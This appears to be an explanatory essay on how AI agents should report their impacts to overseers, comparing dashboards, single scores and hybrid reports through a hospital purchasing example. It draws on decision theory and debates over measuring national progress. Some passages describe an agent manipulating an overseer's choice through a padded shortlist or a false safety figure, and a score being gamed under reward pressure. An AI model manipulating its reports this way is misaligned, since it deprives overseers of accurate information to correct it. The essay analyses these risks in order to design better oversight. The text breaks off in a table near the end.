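# Should AI agents report their impacts to overseers as dashboards or as single scores?

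## What an AI agent has to report and the forms a report can take

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction. An organisation might give one the job of buying supplies, repairing software or assigning staff. Any of these jobs affects several things at once, such as the budget, people's safety, the environment and outsiders who never dealt with the organisation. An overseer is a person or body entitled to approve, stop, correct or reward what an agent does. Few overseers can follow every step, so most rely on a report. The report can combine the effects into one number, list them separately, or do some of both.

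Statisticians have argued for decades over whether to measure how countries fare with a dashboard or a single number, such as gross domestic product (GDP). No experiment seems to have compared these forms of report for AI agents yet. Most of the relevant evidence comes from people reading reports on hospitals, schools, companies and nations, and it applies only partly to agents.

The overseer varies from case to case. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes the developer of the underlying model, the deployer who builds and runs a system on it, and the user who gives the system a goal. Any of these may oversee the agent, and so may someone the paper does not list, such as a hospital board.

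### Three plans from a purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital group lets an agent compare suppliers of medical goods. The agent gives its overseer, the head of procurement, three plans. It rates each plan from 0 to 10 (10 is best) on savings, reliability of supply and the safety of the suppliers' workers. Each of these is an impact dimension, meaning one kind of consequence measured separately. Plan A gets 10 for savings, 8 for reliability and 1 for worker safety. Plan B gets 5, 6 and 5. Plan C gets 2, 6 and 10.

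| Form of report | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score (plain average) | 6.3 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Dashboard (savings / reliability / worker safety) | 10 / 8 / 1 | 5 / 6 / 5 | 2 / 6 / 10 |
| Score with breakdown | 6.3 (10, 8, 1) | 5.3 (5, 6, 5) | 6.0 (2, 6, 10) |
| Score with a floor of 3 on worker safety | ruled out | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Score with exceptions below 3 | 6.3, warning: worker safety 1 | 5.3, no warning | 6.0, warning: savings 2 |

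A single score is one number or grade computed from several impact dimensions. To compute it, someone must choose weights, which are numbers that set how much each dimension counts. The average in the table weights all three dimensions equally, and other weights can change the order of the plans. Plan A comes first here because its savings make up for its very poor figure on worker safety. Offsetting a bad result on one dimension with a good result on another is called compensation.

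A dashboard shows each dimension separately and gives no overall figure. The head of procurement sees the 1 immediately, but she has to work out for herself how much money it is worth, because the dashboard doesn't rank the plans.

Hybrid reports give a single score together with its parts, minimum levels or warnings. The simplest version shows the breakdown beside the score. Another adds a floor, which is a minimum that a plan must meet on one dimension regardless of its results on the others. A floor of 3 on worker safety rules out plan A, however much money it saves, and leaves plan C in the lead. A report of exceptions keeps the overall score but lists a dimension only when it crosses a warning line. With the line at 3 for every dimension, plans A and C both carry a warning, and only plan B, which has the lowest overall score, has none.

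The same nine ratings can therefore make A, C or B look best, depending on which judgement somebody made in advance about how to weigh the dimensions, where to put a floor, or when to raise a warning. Hybrids still require such judgements, and a floor of 3 needs justifying just as much as a weight of one third does.

### What an overseer does with the report

An overseer may read the report to notice trouble and step in. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Their remedies include requiring approval before important actions and keeping a ledger of what the agent has done. For this purpose, the overseer needs unusual items to stand out while she can still act on them, but she doesn't need to know which of several plans is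 best overall. An average is a poor fit because it can hold steady while savings rise and worker safety collapses. A ledger of ten thousand purchases might be no better if nobody has time to read it. Shavit and colleagues similarly worry that a user who must give many approvals quickly may become a "rubber stamp".

A report used to choose between options has to meet different demands. The head of procurement can sign only one of the three contracts, so she has to rank them whether or not the report does. *On dashboards and indicators* (Fleurbaey, 2026), a policy brief on measuring social progress, argues that if a decision-maker's choices are consistent with one another, they reflect some ranking of the dimensions, which a numerical formula can represent. On this view, a decision-maker who gets a dashboard without a score has to make up the score in her head. Fleurbaey also argues that a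 score needs its components, because when it falls, everybody wants to know why, and nobody can tell without them. He concludes that a dashboard and a score should always go together.

Fleurbaey's argument is strong when people use a report to choose between options, and weaker when they use it for other purposes. Someone who checks a dashboard for warning signs is not ranking options. And people who choose between contracts are often inconsistent or undecided about what they value, in which case there may be no hidden formula for the report to reveal. Fleurbaey thinks that a society whose members disagree about ethics needs several scores, each with its own dashboard. A hospital's finance director and its ethics committee might well need separate scores and dashboards too.

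In *Counting What Counts* (2026), the United Nations' High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators for countries. The group considered dashboards good at locating strengths and weaknesses, but conceded that when one indicator rises and another falls, a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall. It therefore also recommended developing a few headline figures. Its members could not agree on which ones, but they agreed that any such figure requires explicit choices about weights and that different assumptions can lead to markedly different results.

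Some designers deliberately stop before the combining step. In *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, the philosophers Jenkins and Nericcio (2023) propose a "Human Impact Scorecard" for machine-learning systems, with separate measures of the effects on people's health, freedom, relationships and so on. In one of their cases, a hospital procurement officer must choose between two systems for diagnosing an eye disease. The systems differ in their rates of false alarms and missed cases, so the officer has to decide whether needless treatment or late treatment is worse. The scorecard would supply measures of both, but the project does not extend to turning them into a ranking, and Jenkins and Nericcio insist that "the analysis is not the decision". They add that a scorecard can be useful without picking a winner, because it can narrow down the set of acceptable options, as when a head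 of procurement rules out plan A and has only two plans left to compare.

Overseers also use reports to judge the agent itself. After a year, the hospital group will want to know whether the agent buys better than the staff it replaced, and whether to trust it with larger contracts. These questions call for figures that stay comparable across hundreds of purchases, which favors a score. But a flawed score also does the most damage in this use, because when an overseer selects or rewards the agent by it, it distorts all the decisions that follow, not just the choice of one contract. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people or systems are rewarded for it. If the hospital group keeps whichever agent has the highest average, it will tend to keep agents that propose plans like A.

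### What products and proposals show today

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent handles incidents in cloud software, such as an outage or a failing service. Microsoft's *Track Incident Value* describes an overseer's screen with four headline figures at the top: engineering hours saved, the share of incidents that the agent resolved or helped to resolve, the median time to bring an incident under control, and a quality rating of up to five stars. A grid below them has a row for each response plan (the instructions for handling a type of incident) and seven columns, including the plan's level of autonomy, success rate and star rating. Success rates of 70% or more appear in green, and those under 40% appear in red. The overseer can click on a chart to see the incidents behind it, and from there open a record of what the agent did.

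This is a fairly detailed hybrid report. The stars come from an automated evaluation called Intent Met, which grades each finished job from 1 (completely unresolved) to 5 (exceptionally resolved). Microsoft presents the average as "one number that captures overall agent quality". That description is rather broad, since hours saved and speed have their own cards, and none of the four headline figures measures damage that the agent's own repairs might cause. A scheduled task that is still waiting for a user to act automatically gets a 3, so a middling average can reflect mediocre work or a slow user. The success rate is also ambiguous. When a plan's rate stays low, Microsoft suggests rewriting the plan's instructions or giving it more autonomy. These remedies address different faults, and the overseer would have to open the individual incidents to find out which fault the plan has.

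By contrast, GitHub's *Measuring Impact*, a guide to agents that run automated jobs on software projects, tells teams to read cost signals alongside outcome signals: "Do not try to collapse them into a single score." The main reason is that cost estimates arrive before outcomes do. A change the agent proposes may matter only once a person accepts it, and a problem it reports may create value only once somebody fixes it. The suggested first dashboard shows the number of runs, how many succeeded, what they cost, how much of the output was useful, and how much of it people accepted over time.

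The hospital would face the same lag, but worse. It knows the savings on the day it signs, but it learns about reliability over the following months, and about injuries in a supplier's factory perhaps years later, if at all. A score computed at signing would combine one known price with two forecasts, and a reader couldn't tell that from the number. GitHub also recommends watching a combined figure, cost per successful run, but unlike the hospital's score, that ratio has a meaning a reader can state in ordinary words.

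Research prototypes vary just as much. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes an interface in which a supervising program splits a task into criteria it can verify, judges each against the agent's transcript and files, and produces an audit report. The dashboard in *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) is for organisations with thousands of agents. It charts how they run and how often humans intervene, which describes the agents' activity rather than their effects on the world. *Recursive Governance* (2026) instead proposes a number for an agent's risk, based on the harm it could do, its autonomy and the complexity of its tools. The harm component, scored from 1 to 10, covers financial and operational harm, so an injury to a factory worker would count only through its effects on the business.

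Adding detail to a score does not guarantee that readers will treat the score with the right caution. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a hybrid that ranks AI companies on risk and lets readers expand each score into the tests behind it. Of the 21 people who explored it, 12 gave a rating of 4 or 5 to the statement that the dashboard makes clear that one aggregate score is not enough to call a company safe, and the other nine were less sure. The sample is tiny and the questions concern models, not agents' reports on their own work, but the designers had set out to keep readers from treating one score as enough.

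### The Agentic Oversight Index

The most explicit recent proposal for a single score comes from Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, who write about personal agents that act for one user over long periods. They want to credit an agent for what it delivers and charge it for the human supervision it needs. Their Agentic Oversight Index is

AOI = U − λP

where U is the net value of the agent's work and P is the burden of overseeing it. The weight λ, which must be above zero, fixes how much value one unit of burden cancels. Net value comes from

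U = tanh((V − C) / s)

Here V is the value delivered to the user, C is the agent's running cost, and s is a reference scale for the task. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so an agent cannot reach an enormous index through one very valuable action.

In the version that Wu and colleagues work out in detail, the burden P is itself a weighted sum of how often people intervene, how long they supervise, how hard the decisions are that the agent passes to them, and how much auditing they must do. This sum is then divided by the burden of doing the whole task without an agent. At P = 0 the agent needs no oversight, at P = 1 overseeing it takes people as much effort as doing the task themselves, and above 1 it takes more.

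Wu and colleagues subtract the burden instead of dividing by it because a ratio would grow without limit as oversight approached zero. An agent that destroys value also has a negative U, and dividing that by a larger burden brings it closer to zero, so extra supervision would make a harmful agent look better. With subtraction, more burden always lowers the index.

When λ is 0.5, two agents that differ in both net value and supervision needs can have the same index. Suppose one agent delivers net value equal to the reference scale, so U is about 0.76, and needs 60% of the human-only effort to supervise. Its index is 0.76 − 0.30 = 0.46. Another delivers half as much net value, so U is about 0.46, but it needs no supervision, so its index is also 0.46. An organisation short of results would want the first agent and one short of staff would want the second, but neither could use the index alone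 to choose between them.

The index has a further problem when the supervisor's job is to protect other people. If the head of procurement stops checking suppliers' factories, P falls and the index rises, at least until something goes wrong that the user cares about. Harm to the workers lowers the index only if somebody has counted it in V, the value to the user. Wu and colleagues handle safety separately, through technical controls and insurance, and they call their detailed formulas illustrative. The index makes sense as a measure of how much work an agent saves its user, but it would be a poor report on everything the agent affects.

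### Form, accuracy and reward

A report can be in a good form and still contain false figures. Suppose the purchasing agent never found the factory inspection records and entered a 7 for worker safety under plan A. The dashboard would show the 7, the average would rise from 6.3 to 8.3, and the plan would easily clear the floor. *Agentic Dashboards* (2026), which deals with displays that agents build for experts, warns that such a display may look right even when the analysis beneath it is flawed. But an overseer who sees a separate figure for worker safety can check it against an independent audit, which can't be done with the average alone.

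An accurate measure can still leave out something important. The systemic-risk dashboard paper gives the example of a model that refuses to write any code, which would look perfectly safe on a test of cyberattacks. A report can also omit a whole dimension. The hospital's agent does not report carbon emissions, so overseers cannot learn about them from its figures on savings, reliability and worker safety, however those figures are arranged.

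An agent's reward is separate from its report. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, the reward is the number that training pushes a system to increase. Standard versions of the method need the reward to be a single number, but a report to a human can take other forms. A company could train its purchasing agent on one number and still give the head of procurement a full dashboard, or train it on a formula with strict floors and send the board only an average. The report can affect the reward when the overseer's decisions are used in training. If she sees only the scores, 6.3 against 6.0, she approves plan A, and if her approvals serve as the reward, the agent learns to propose more plans like it.

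## What theory says is lost and gained in a single score

When the head of procurement approves plan A on a score of 6.3 against 6.0, she relies on weights that somebody else picked. A weighted score for the three plans has the form

S = w₁ × savings + w₂ × reliability + w₃ × worker safety

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights put plan A first. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, C leads with 6.4, ahead of A with 5.8 and B with 5.3. If savings and reliability split whatever weight is left over equally, A and C tie when worker safety has a weight of 5/14, or about 0.357. So a designer who nudges that weight from 33% to 36% changes which contract the hospital signs, and it's hard to imagine anyone defending 33% against 36%.

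The order can also change when the weights stay the same, because the effect of a weight depends on the scale it applies to. Suppose savings of $1 million earn 10 points, and the designer resets the scale so that it takes $2 million to earn 10. The savings ratings halve, to 5, 2.5 and 1. With equal weights, C now leads with 5.67, while A has 4.67 and B has 4.5.

*Beyond GDP* (Munda 2012), a paper on measuring national prosperity, shows that the ratio of two weights in a weighted sum is the rate at which one indicator is exchanged for the other. Designers usually choose weights to express each indicator's importance instead. On the original scale, equal weights make one point of worker safety worth one point of savings, or $100,000, so the nine-point difference in worker safety between A and C counts for $900,000. The head of procurement could have a firm opinion about whether that difference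 is worth $900,000, even if she has none about a weight of "one third".

Plan B never gets the highest score, whatever the weights. Averaging A and C on each dimension gives 6, 7 and 5.5, which beats B's 5, 6 and 5 throughout. The score of this average is always halfway between the scores of A and C, so at least one of those two must score above B. But the hospital can't sign an average of two contracts. Among the plans it can sign, B is an undominated option, meaning that no alternative matches or beats it on every dimension while beating it on at least one. A is worse than B for the workers, and C saves less than B. An overseer who wants to avoid a very bad result on any dimension has a sensible reason to pick B, but that reason can't be captured by any set of weights.

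B can win under other formulas. A floor of 4 on every dimension rules out A for its worker safety and C for its savings, leaving only B. B also wins if the score is the lowest of the three ratings, or if it is their geometric mean (the cube root of their product), which is 5.31 for B, 4.93 for C and 4.31 for A. But a floor of 4 treats 3.9 as disqualifying and 4.0 as fine. Under the geometric mean, raising worker safety from 5 to 6 makes up for a loss of 1.67 points of savings in a plan that starts with 10, but only 0.33 points in a plan that starts with 2. So the same safety improvement is worth less money in a plan that saves little, which is hard to justify to the workers.

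### When a weighted sum is right

The standard condition for adding up comes from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a textbook of decision theory. They call it additive independence. It holds when a person's preferences among gambles depend only on the odds of each result on each dimension taken separately, and never on which results occur together. If it holds, a sum represents her preferences:

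u = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is the result on dimension i, the function uᵢ converts that result into a value, and kᵢ is its weight. The plain average also requires every uᵢ to be a straight line, so going from 1 to 2 on worker safety matters as much as going from 9 to 10. The geometric mean can rank B first because it ranks plans by the sum of the logarithms of their ratings, which is still a sum but makes each uᵢ a curve.

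The condition fails if, for example, the hospital has two suppliers of surgical gloves and needs at least one of them to deliver. Each supplier's delivery is a dimension, rated 10 if the gloves arrive and 0 if they don't. Under one arrangement, a coin toss decides whether both suppliers deliver or neither does, perhaps because they share a factory. Under another, exactly one delivers, and the coin decides which. Each supplier delivers half the time under both arrangements, so the expected average is 5 either way. But the first arrangement leaves surgeons without gloves half the time, and the second never does. Changing the curves uᵢ doesn't help, because the hospital's preference depends on which deliveries happen together. For ventilators and their tubing, the hospital would prefer the arrangement that delivers both or neither, because one is useless without the other.

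The head of procurement could test her own preferences in the same way. She would choose between two coin tosses. The first gives her either a contract that rates 10 on both savings and worker safety or one that rates 1 on both. The second gives her either a contract that rates 10 on savings and 1 on safety or one with those ratings reversed. If she clearly prefers one toss, a weighted sum misrepresents what she wants.

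When the results are certain, a related condition matters, which Munda calls mutual preferential independence. The way a person trades some indicators against each other must not depend on the levels of the rest. This might fail if the agent also reported the hospital's warehouse stock, because the hospital would give up a lot of reliability for a discount if it had six months of supplies, but none if it had two days' worth. Munda complains that designers of indices rarely check for this condition. It concerns people's preferences, which can be independent even when the indicators move together, so he overstates it when he writes that indicators such as GDP and unemployment must have no relationship.

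### Rankings, and values that resist comparison

A designer who distrusts rates of exchange between dimensions might discard the ratings and keep only the order of the plans on each dimension. This approach is limited by a relative of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting. As Munda recounts, Arrow and Hervé Raynaud (1986) treated each indicator as a voter and set three requirements for a method of combining them. First, the method must work for any set of values and respect unanimity. Second, its ranking must depend only on the options being compared, so that leaving out a poor option doesn't change how the others rank. Third, its preference for one option over another must grow with the number of indicators in favour. The only methods that meet all three requirements copy the ranking of one indicator and ignore the others.

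The requirement about forgotten options is easy to violate. One method gives each plan points for its place on each dimension: two for first, one for second and none for last, with ties split. Plan A gets 4 points, and B and C get 2.5 each. If we add plan D, rated 1, 5 and 3, and plan E, rated 0, 4 and 4, both are worse than B and C on every dimension, and nobody would approve them. But with five plans, the points for each dimension run from four for first to none for last, so A gets 8 while B and C get 8.5, and A is no longer first. An agent that draws up its own shortlist could therefore determine the result without misreporting any rating.

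Munda prefers a method that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. It compares the options two at a time, adds up the weights of the indicators that favour each, and picks the ranking with the most support across all pairs. He calls it non-compensatory because it ignores how much one option beats another by on each indicator, and he thinks it suits weights that express importance. In a test on a 2005 index of environmental sustainability, switching to this method moved 43 of 146 countries by more than ten places. Indonesia, which had very poor results on some indicators, fell from 75th to 114th.

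Condorcet's method doesn't protect against disasters, as the three plans show. Plan A beats both rivals on savings and reliability, so the method puts it first with equal weights, and also with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, where the weighted sum chose C. A's rating of 1 for worker safety counts only as a lost comparison, and a 4 would have counted the same. A hospital that wants to rule out terrible results has to set a minimum acceptable rating.

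Arrow's obstacle disappears once the ratings measure strength on a common scale, as a weighted sum assumes. Some philosophers doubt that a common scale always exists. Munda borrows Peter Geach's argument that a good car is a means of transport but not necessarily a good one, for instance in a medieval city centre. What is good depends on the purpose, and Munda concludes that a single yardstick only makes sense for a single objective. Calories are enough to compare foods for someone who only wants to lose weight, but not for someone who also cares about taste and cost.

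is about as far as many people get when somebody asks them which of two such meals is better. Still, Geach's point shows only that a comparison needs a purpose, and the head of procurement has one: she must sign a contract.

Philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have developed a more troublesome argument based on small improvements. Suppose the head of procurement can't decide between A and C, and the supplier behind A offers another $1,000 off. If the two plans had been exactly equal, the discount would make A better. Most people in her position would remain undecided, which suggests that neither plan was better and that they weren't equal. Chang says such options are "on a par". John Broome replies that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", and a sceptic could add that she just doesn't know yet which plan she prefers.

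The overseer doesn't have to settle this to get a useful report. Munda himself holds that options without a common measure can still be compared. The agent could report that plan A leads when worker safety is weighted below 36%, that plan C leads above that, and that plan B never leads but is the only one with no rating under 5. This leaves the disputed judgement to the overseer, who is entitled to make it.

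### What an ideal reader gains from the dashboard

The strongest theoretical result in favour of dashboards comes from the statistician David Blackwell. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) built on a way of comparing two sources of evidence by what a decision-maker can achieve with each. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) extended the results to sources with infinitely many possible outcomes.

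The theorem uses the idea of a garbling. One report is a garbling of another if somebody who had only the other report could produce it, perhaps by adding random noise. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the theorem as the equivalence of three conditions on a pair of reports:

- the poorer report is a garbling of the richer one;
- any strategy that a reader can carry out with the poorer report, she can also carry out with the richer one;
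- every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with the richer report, whatever her prior beliefs and whatever her mistakes cost her.

A Bayesian decision-maker updates her beliefs by the rules of probability and takes the action with the best expected result. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* adds an equivalent test from Morris DeGroot, in which the richer report must reduce expected uncertainty at least as much as the other on every measure of uncertainty in a broad mathematical class.

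A score computed from a dashboard is a garbling of that dashboard with no added noise. It can never be more useful to an ideal reader than the dashboard, because she can compute the score herself, ignore everything else and do whatever a reader of the score would have done.

How much an overseer gains from a dashboard depends on what she has to decide. Suppose that half of the plans scoring 5 are dangerous, with ratings of 9, 5 and 1, and the other half are safe, with 5 on everything. Signing a safe plan earns the hospital $40,000, and signing a dangerous one costs it $100,000. An overseer who sees only the 5 would lose an average of $30,000 per plan she signed, so she declines them all and gains nothing. With the dashboard, she signs only the safe half and gains an average of $20,000 per plan offered. If the hospital cared only about the average rating, the dashboard would be worth nothing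 to it.

The theorem covers only scores that the reader could calculate from the dashboard. If a score includes carbon emissions and the dashboard leaves them out, neither is a garbling of the other, and each will suit some readers better. A score's weights can also carry information that the reader may not be able to get from the measures alone. If a statistician derived the weights from years of accident records, they reflect how well each measure predicts injuries.

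Blackwell's theorem also assumes that reading takes no time or effort. On a routine order of gloves, the dashboard might improve the expected result by a dollar, but the two minutes spent reading it would be worth more than that. Real readers may also combine the figures badly, a possibility that laboratory experiments have examined. These are good reasons to show a busy overseer a score, but they don't justify hiding its parts from her.

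The theorem further assumes that the report has no influence on the thing it describes. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, presents a model by the economist Bengt Holmström in which it does. A worker's result is

X = θ + a + ε

where θ is ability, a is effort and ε is luck. The manager sees only X, and the worker wants her to think highly of his ability. Effort costs him a²/2. In equilibrium, where the manager correctly anticipates his effort, he chooses

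a* = σθ² / (σθ² + σε²)

Here σθ² and σε² are the variances of ability and luck, or how much each varies. If both are 1, effort is 1/2. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* then sets two variations as exercises. In one, the manager also sees a second signal of ability, as noisy as the result, and effort drops to 1/3 because she relies less on the result, which the worker can influence. In the other, she sees an equally noisy signal of luck instead, and effort rises to 2/3. Both signals leave her better informed, but the signal of ability reduces the worker's effort. An AI agent has no career to worry about, so the model applies only where training rewards an agent for its overseer's good opinion.

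### Judging and steering the agent

Holmström also worked out which measures an employer should use when she pays somebody whose effort she can't see. In his 1979 model, the best payment s satisfies

1/u′(s) = λ + μ × fₐ/f

Here u′(s) is the worker's extra satisfaction from one more dollar, and λ and μ are positive constants. The ratio fₐ/f is the proportional increase in the likelihood of the observed results when effort rises slightly. Under the informativeness principle, a further measure belongs in the pay formula exactly when it changes this ratio, that is, when it provides information about the worker's effort that the other measures don't.

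A single score can include measures that the agent doesn't control. If the world price of gloves fell by 20%, much of the purchasing agent's savings came from luck. Anyone judging the agent should therefore consider the world price, even though the agent didn't affect it and it wouldn't belong in a report on the agent's impacts.

In 1989, Rajiv Banker and Srikant Datar asked when the employer can replace all the measures with one weighted sum and lose nothing. A simple case is that of independent measures with normally distributed errors. If one unit of effort raises measure xᵢ by βᵢ on average from its expected level mᵢ, and its variance is σᵢ², then

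fₐ/f = Σ βᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ)/σᵢ²

Pay depends on the measures only through this weighted sum, so a single score is enough. Each measure's weight is its sensitivity to effort divided by its variance. Suppose effort raises savings by 2 points with a variance of 4, and reliability by 1 point with a variance of 1. The weights are then 0.5 and 1, so a point of reliability counts twice as much as a point of savings.

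This calculation leaves out how much the hospital values savings or reliability. Those values should determine the weights in a score used to choose contracts, but the weights in a score used to judge the agent should depend on what can be learned about the agent from each measure. If injury figures arrive late and depend mostly on chance, worker safety might deserve the largest weight in choosing a contract and almost none in the agent's annual review. A company that uses one score for both purposes will get at least one of them wrong unless the two sets of weights happen to agree.

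Banker and Datar's result concerns a worker who decides only how hard to work. In 1991, Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered workers who also decide how to divide their effort between tasks. Suppose that the purchasing agent can make 100 searches per contract, p of them for lower prices and q for factory inspection records, and that the hospital's benefit is √p + √q. An even split gives a benefit of 14.1. If the agent is rewarded only for savings, it spends all 100 searches on prices and the benefit drops to 10. A larger reward for savings makes no difference, because the agent already spends every search on prices. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no reward for performance.

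Their full model assumes that workers dislike effort and risk, which may have no equivalent in an AI agent. The problem of dividing limited resources still applies, because an agent with a fixed number of searches can do more for one task only by doing fewer for another. A dashboard that omits worker safety would do no better than a score that gives it no weight.

Goodhart's law describes the same danger more generally. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, formulated it in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical relationships tended to break down once governments relied on them for control. This can happen in at least two ways, one of which requires no misbehaviour. Any score contains some error, and picking the highest scorer favours agents whose errors happened to raise their scores. If true quality and error vary equally and follow normal distributions, an agent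 that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. The more agents the hospital tries out, the more it will tend to overrate the highest scorer.

The other way is that people change the measure without changing what it stands for. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) describes a cabinet minister whose president ordered him to do something quickly about the country's low place in the World Bank's Doing Business index. The minister picked the key indicators and raised the ranking markedly with a few simple laws. He readily admitted that they were unlikely to have much effect on the country's development.

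Separate measures would not have stopped him. He knew which laws to change because the index came with its components, and he could have gamed each of them in the same way. But a dashboard can make the pattern easier to spot, since an overseer might notice that the indicators on paperwork had jumped while those on investment had not moved.

### The dispute over measures of national progress

Economists who measure how countries fare have debated these questions using real figures. In 2009 a commission set up by French President Nicolas Sarkozy and led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi named eight dimensions of well-being, including health, education, political voice and the environment, and said they should be considered simultaneously. Its report became a standard reference for people who prefer dashboards to a single replacement for GDP. But the commission also recognised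 that large dashboards lack an overall view, and the United Nations' expert group later agreed.

Ravallion, who directed research at the World Bank, criticized what he called mashup indices, whose makers are free to choose both the ingredients and the weights. He exempted GDP, because economic theory and market prices largely determine how it adds things up. His main complaint was that mashup indices contain rates of exchange between their ingredients that nobody has examined. The United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI), for example, combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Ravallion calculated how much national income per person a country could lose, in return for one more year of life expectancy, without changing its HDI. The amount was almost $9,000 for the richest countries in 2010 and about 50 cents for Zimbabwe.

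The cause was the geometric mean, which the HDI had adopted that year so that a good result on one dimension would no longer fully offset a bad one on another. Because Zimbabwe's income was so low, extra years of life barely raised its score. It would have needed a life expectancy above 150 years to catch up with the next-lowest country. The HDI's defenders replied that the index isn't a complete measure of welfare, so its trade-offs aren't valuations of life. Ravallion answered that the index still implies those valuations, which seems right. A hospital that adopted the geometric mean to protect workers could make the same mistake without noticing.

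The choice of weights can matter even when other weights would produce nearly the same ranking, a similarity designers often cite to defend their choice. Ravallion studied an index that the World Bank used to allocate cheap loans among 77 poor countries, which gave extra weight to good governance. The index had a correlation of 0.96 with an equally weighted version, but the loan formula magnified small differences, so a 1% higher index brought roughly 5% more money. Ravallion estimated that the extra weight on governance raised the allocations of 16 countries by at least 20% and cut those of 15 others by at least as much. Whether weights matter therefore depends on what an overseer does with the score. If she gives all of next year's contracts to the highest-scoring agent, a tiny difference in scores can determine which agent gets them.

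Ravallion was willing to keep such indices, but he wanted their makers to state how much of one component makes up for a loss in another, and to let readers try their own weights. He thought the separate components were more useful for many decisions. For example, a government might be able to give each district either cash or better public services, where some districts are poor but well served and others are richer but poorly served. If it used an index that merges the two problems to decide where to send cash, it would send cash to districts that need clinics instead.

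Alkire and Foster (2011), in *Understandings and Misunderstandings of Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, defended a different kind of index and pointed out that dashboards lose information too. A dashboard usually totals each harm across the whole population, which doesn't show whether the same people suffer several harms at once. If 10 of a factory's 100 workers are injured and 10 aren't paid for overtime, the totals are the same whether 10 workers suffer both harms or 20 suffer one each.

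| Number of workers | Factory 1 | Factory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Injured | 10 | 10 |
| Unpaid for overtime | 10 | 10 |
| Suffering both harms | 10 | 0 |
| Suffering at least one harm | 10 | 20 |

A dashboard with one figure for injuries and one for unpaid overtime shows 10 and 10 for both factories. Any score computed from those totals is also the same for both, whatever its weights. The totals omit whether the same workers suffered both harms. An index computed from individual workers' records contains information that the totals omit, so Blackwell's theorem doesn't imply that the dashboard is at least as useful as that index. The omission is harmless only to a reader who doesn't care which harms occur together, and additive independence requires that indifference.

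Alkire and Foster therefore add up each person's deprivations before they add up people. They count a person as poor if she has at least k deprivations, and multiply the share of people who are poor by the average share of deprivations that the poor suffer. With k = 2, factory 1 gets 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 and factory 2 gets zero. With k = 1, factory 1 still gets 0.10, but factory 2 gets 0.20 × 0.5, which is also 0.10. The scores therefore differ only when k = 2, and in that case factory 2 gets the best possible score even though 20 people there suffer harm.

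That choice can greatly change how many people count as poor. In a study of India with ten dimensions, which Alkire and Foster cite, 97% of people were poor if one deprivation was enough, and 0.1% were poor if all ten were required. Their index should also be reported with its breakdown, like any other. The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo both had a poverty index of 0.39, but poor nutrition contributed 22% of it in Madhya Pradesh and 7% in the Congo.

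The dispute has continued in the current effort to supplement GDP. In *Beyond GDP*, a background paper for a United Nations committee, Alkire, Evans and Foster (2025) judged dashboards, ordinary composite indices and counting indices like their own by eight criteria, and found that only the counting indices met them all. One criterion, that a measure should look at the same person's conditions in several dimensions at once, nearly describes the counting method, which Alkire and Foster invented. Despite the paper's finding, the United Nations' expert group chose a dashboard.

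Alkire and colleagues accept that a dashboard could show some overlaps when several of its indicators come from the same dataset. For the two factories, the dashboard would need only one more line, giving the number of workers who suffer both harms. But a purchasing agent can add that line only if it has records that link injuries and pay for each worker. If the supplier sends one total from its safety office and another from its payroll office, no form of report can show how many workers suffer both.

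## Laboratory experiments on judging with scores and with separate measures

People are rather bad at combining several figures in their heads, so they may lose something when they get a dashboard instead of a score, though an ideal reader who combined the figures perfectly would not. Since Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), psychologists have compared experts who weigh several pieces of information in their heads with simple formulas that use the same information, and the formulas usually match or beat the experts.

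In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such comparisons from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%. In most of the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The experts' experience made little difference, and they did relatively worse when their information included an interview.

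### Random weights against experts

A formula can compete without good weights. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights give the best fit to known outcomes, and "improper" if they come from anywhere else. He and Bernard Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each of five prediction tasks. They put all the measures on a common scale and fixed only the direction of each weight, so that a better test result, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour.

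Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, ran a similar test on hiring. Psychologists had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies, rating each on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then giving an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel tested whether the overall rating or a randomly weighted sum of the seven ratings better predicted how supervisors later rated the candidates' work. They drew 10,000 sets of random weights. The weighted sum predicted better than the psychologists' overall rating in 77% of draws at company A, and in every draw in both samples from company B.

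The table shows correlations with the actual outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The figures for random weights are averages.

| Source and prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawes: neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
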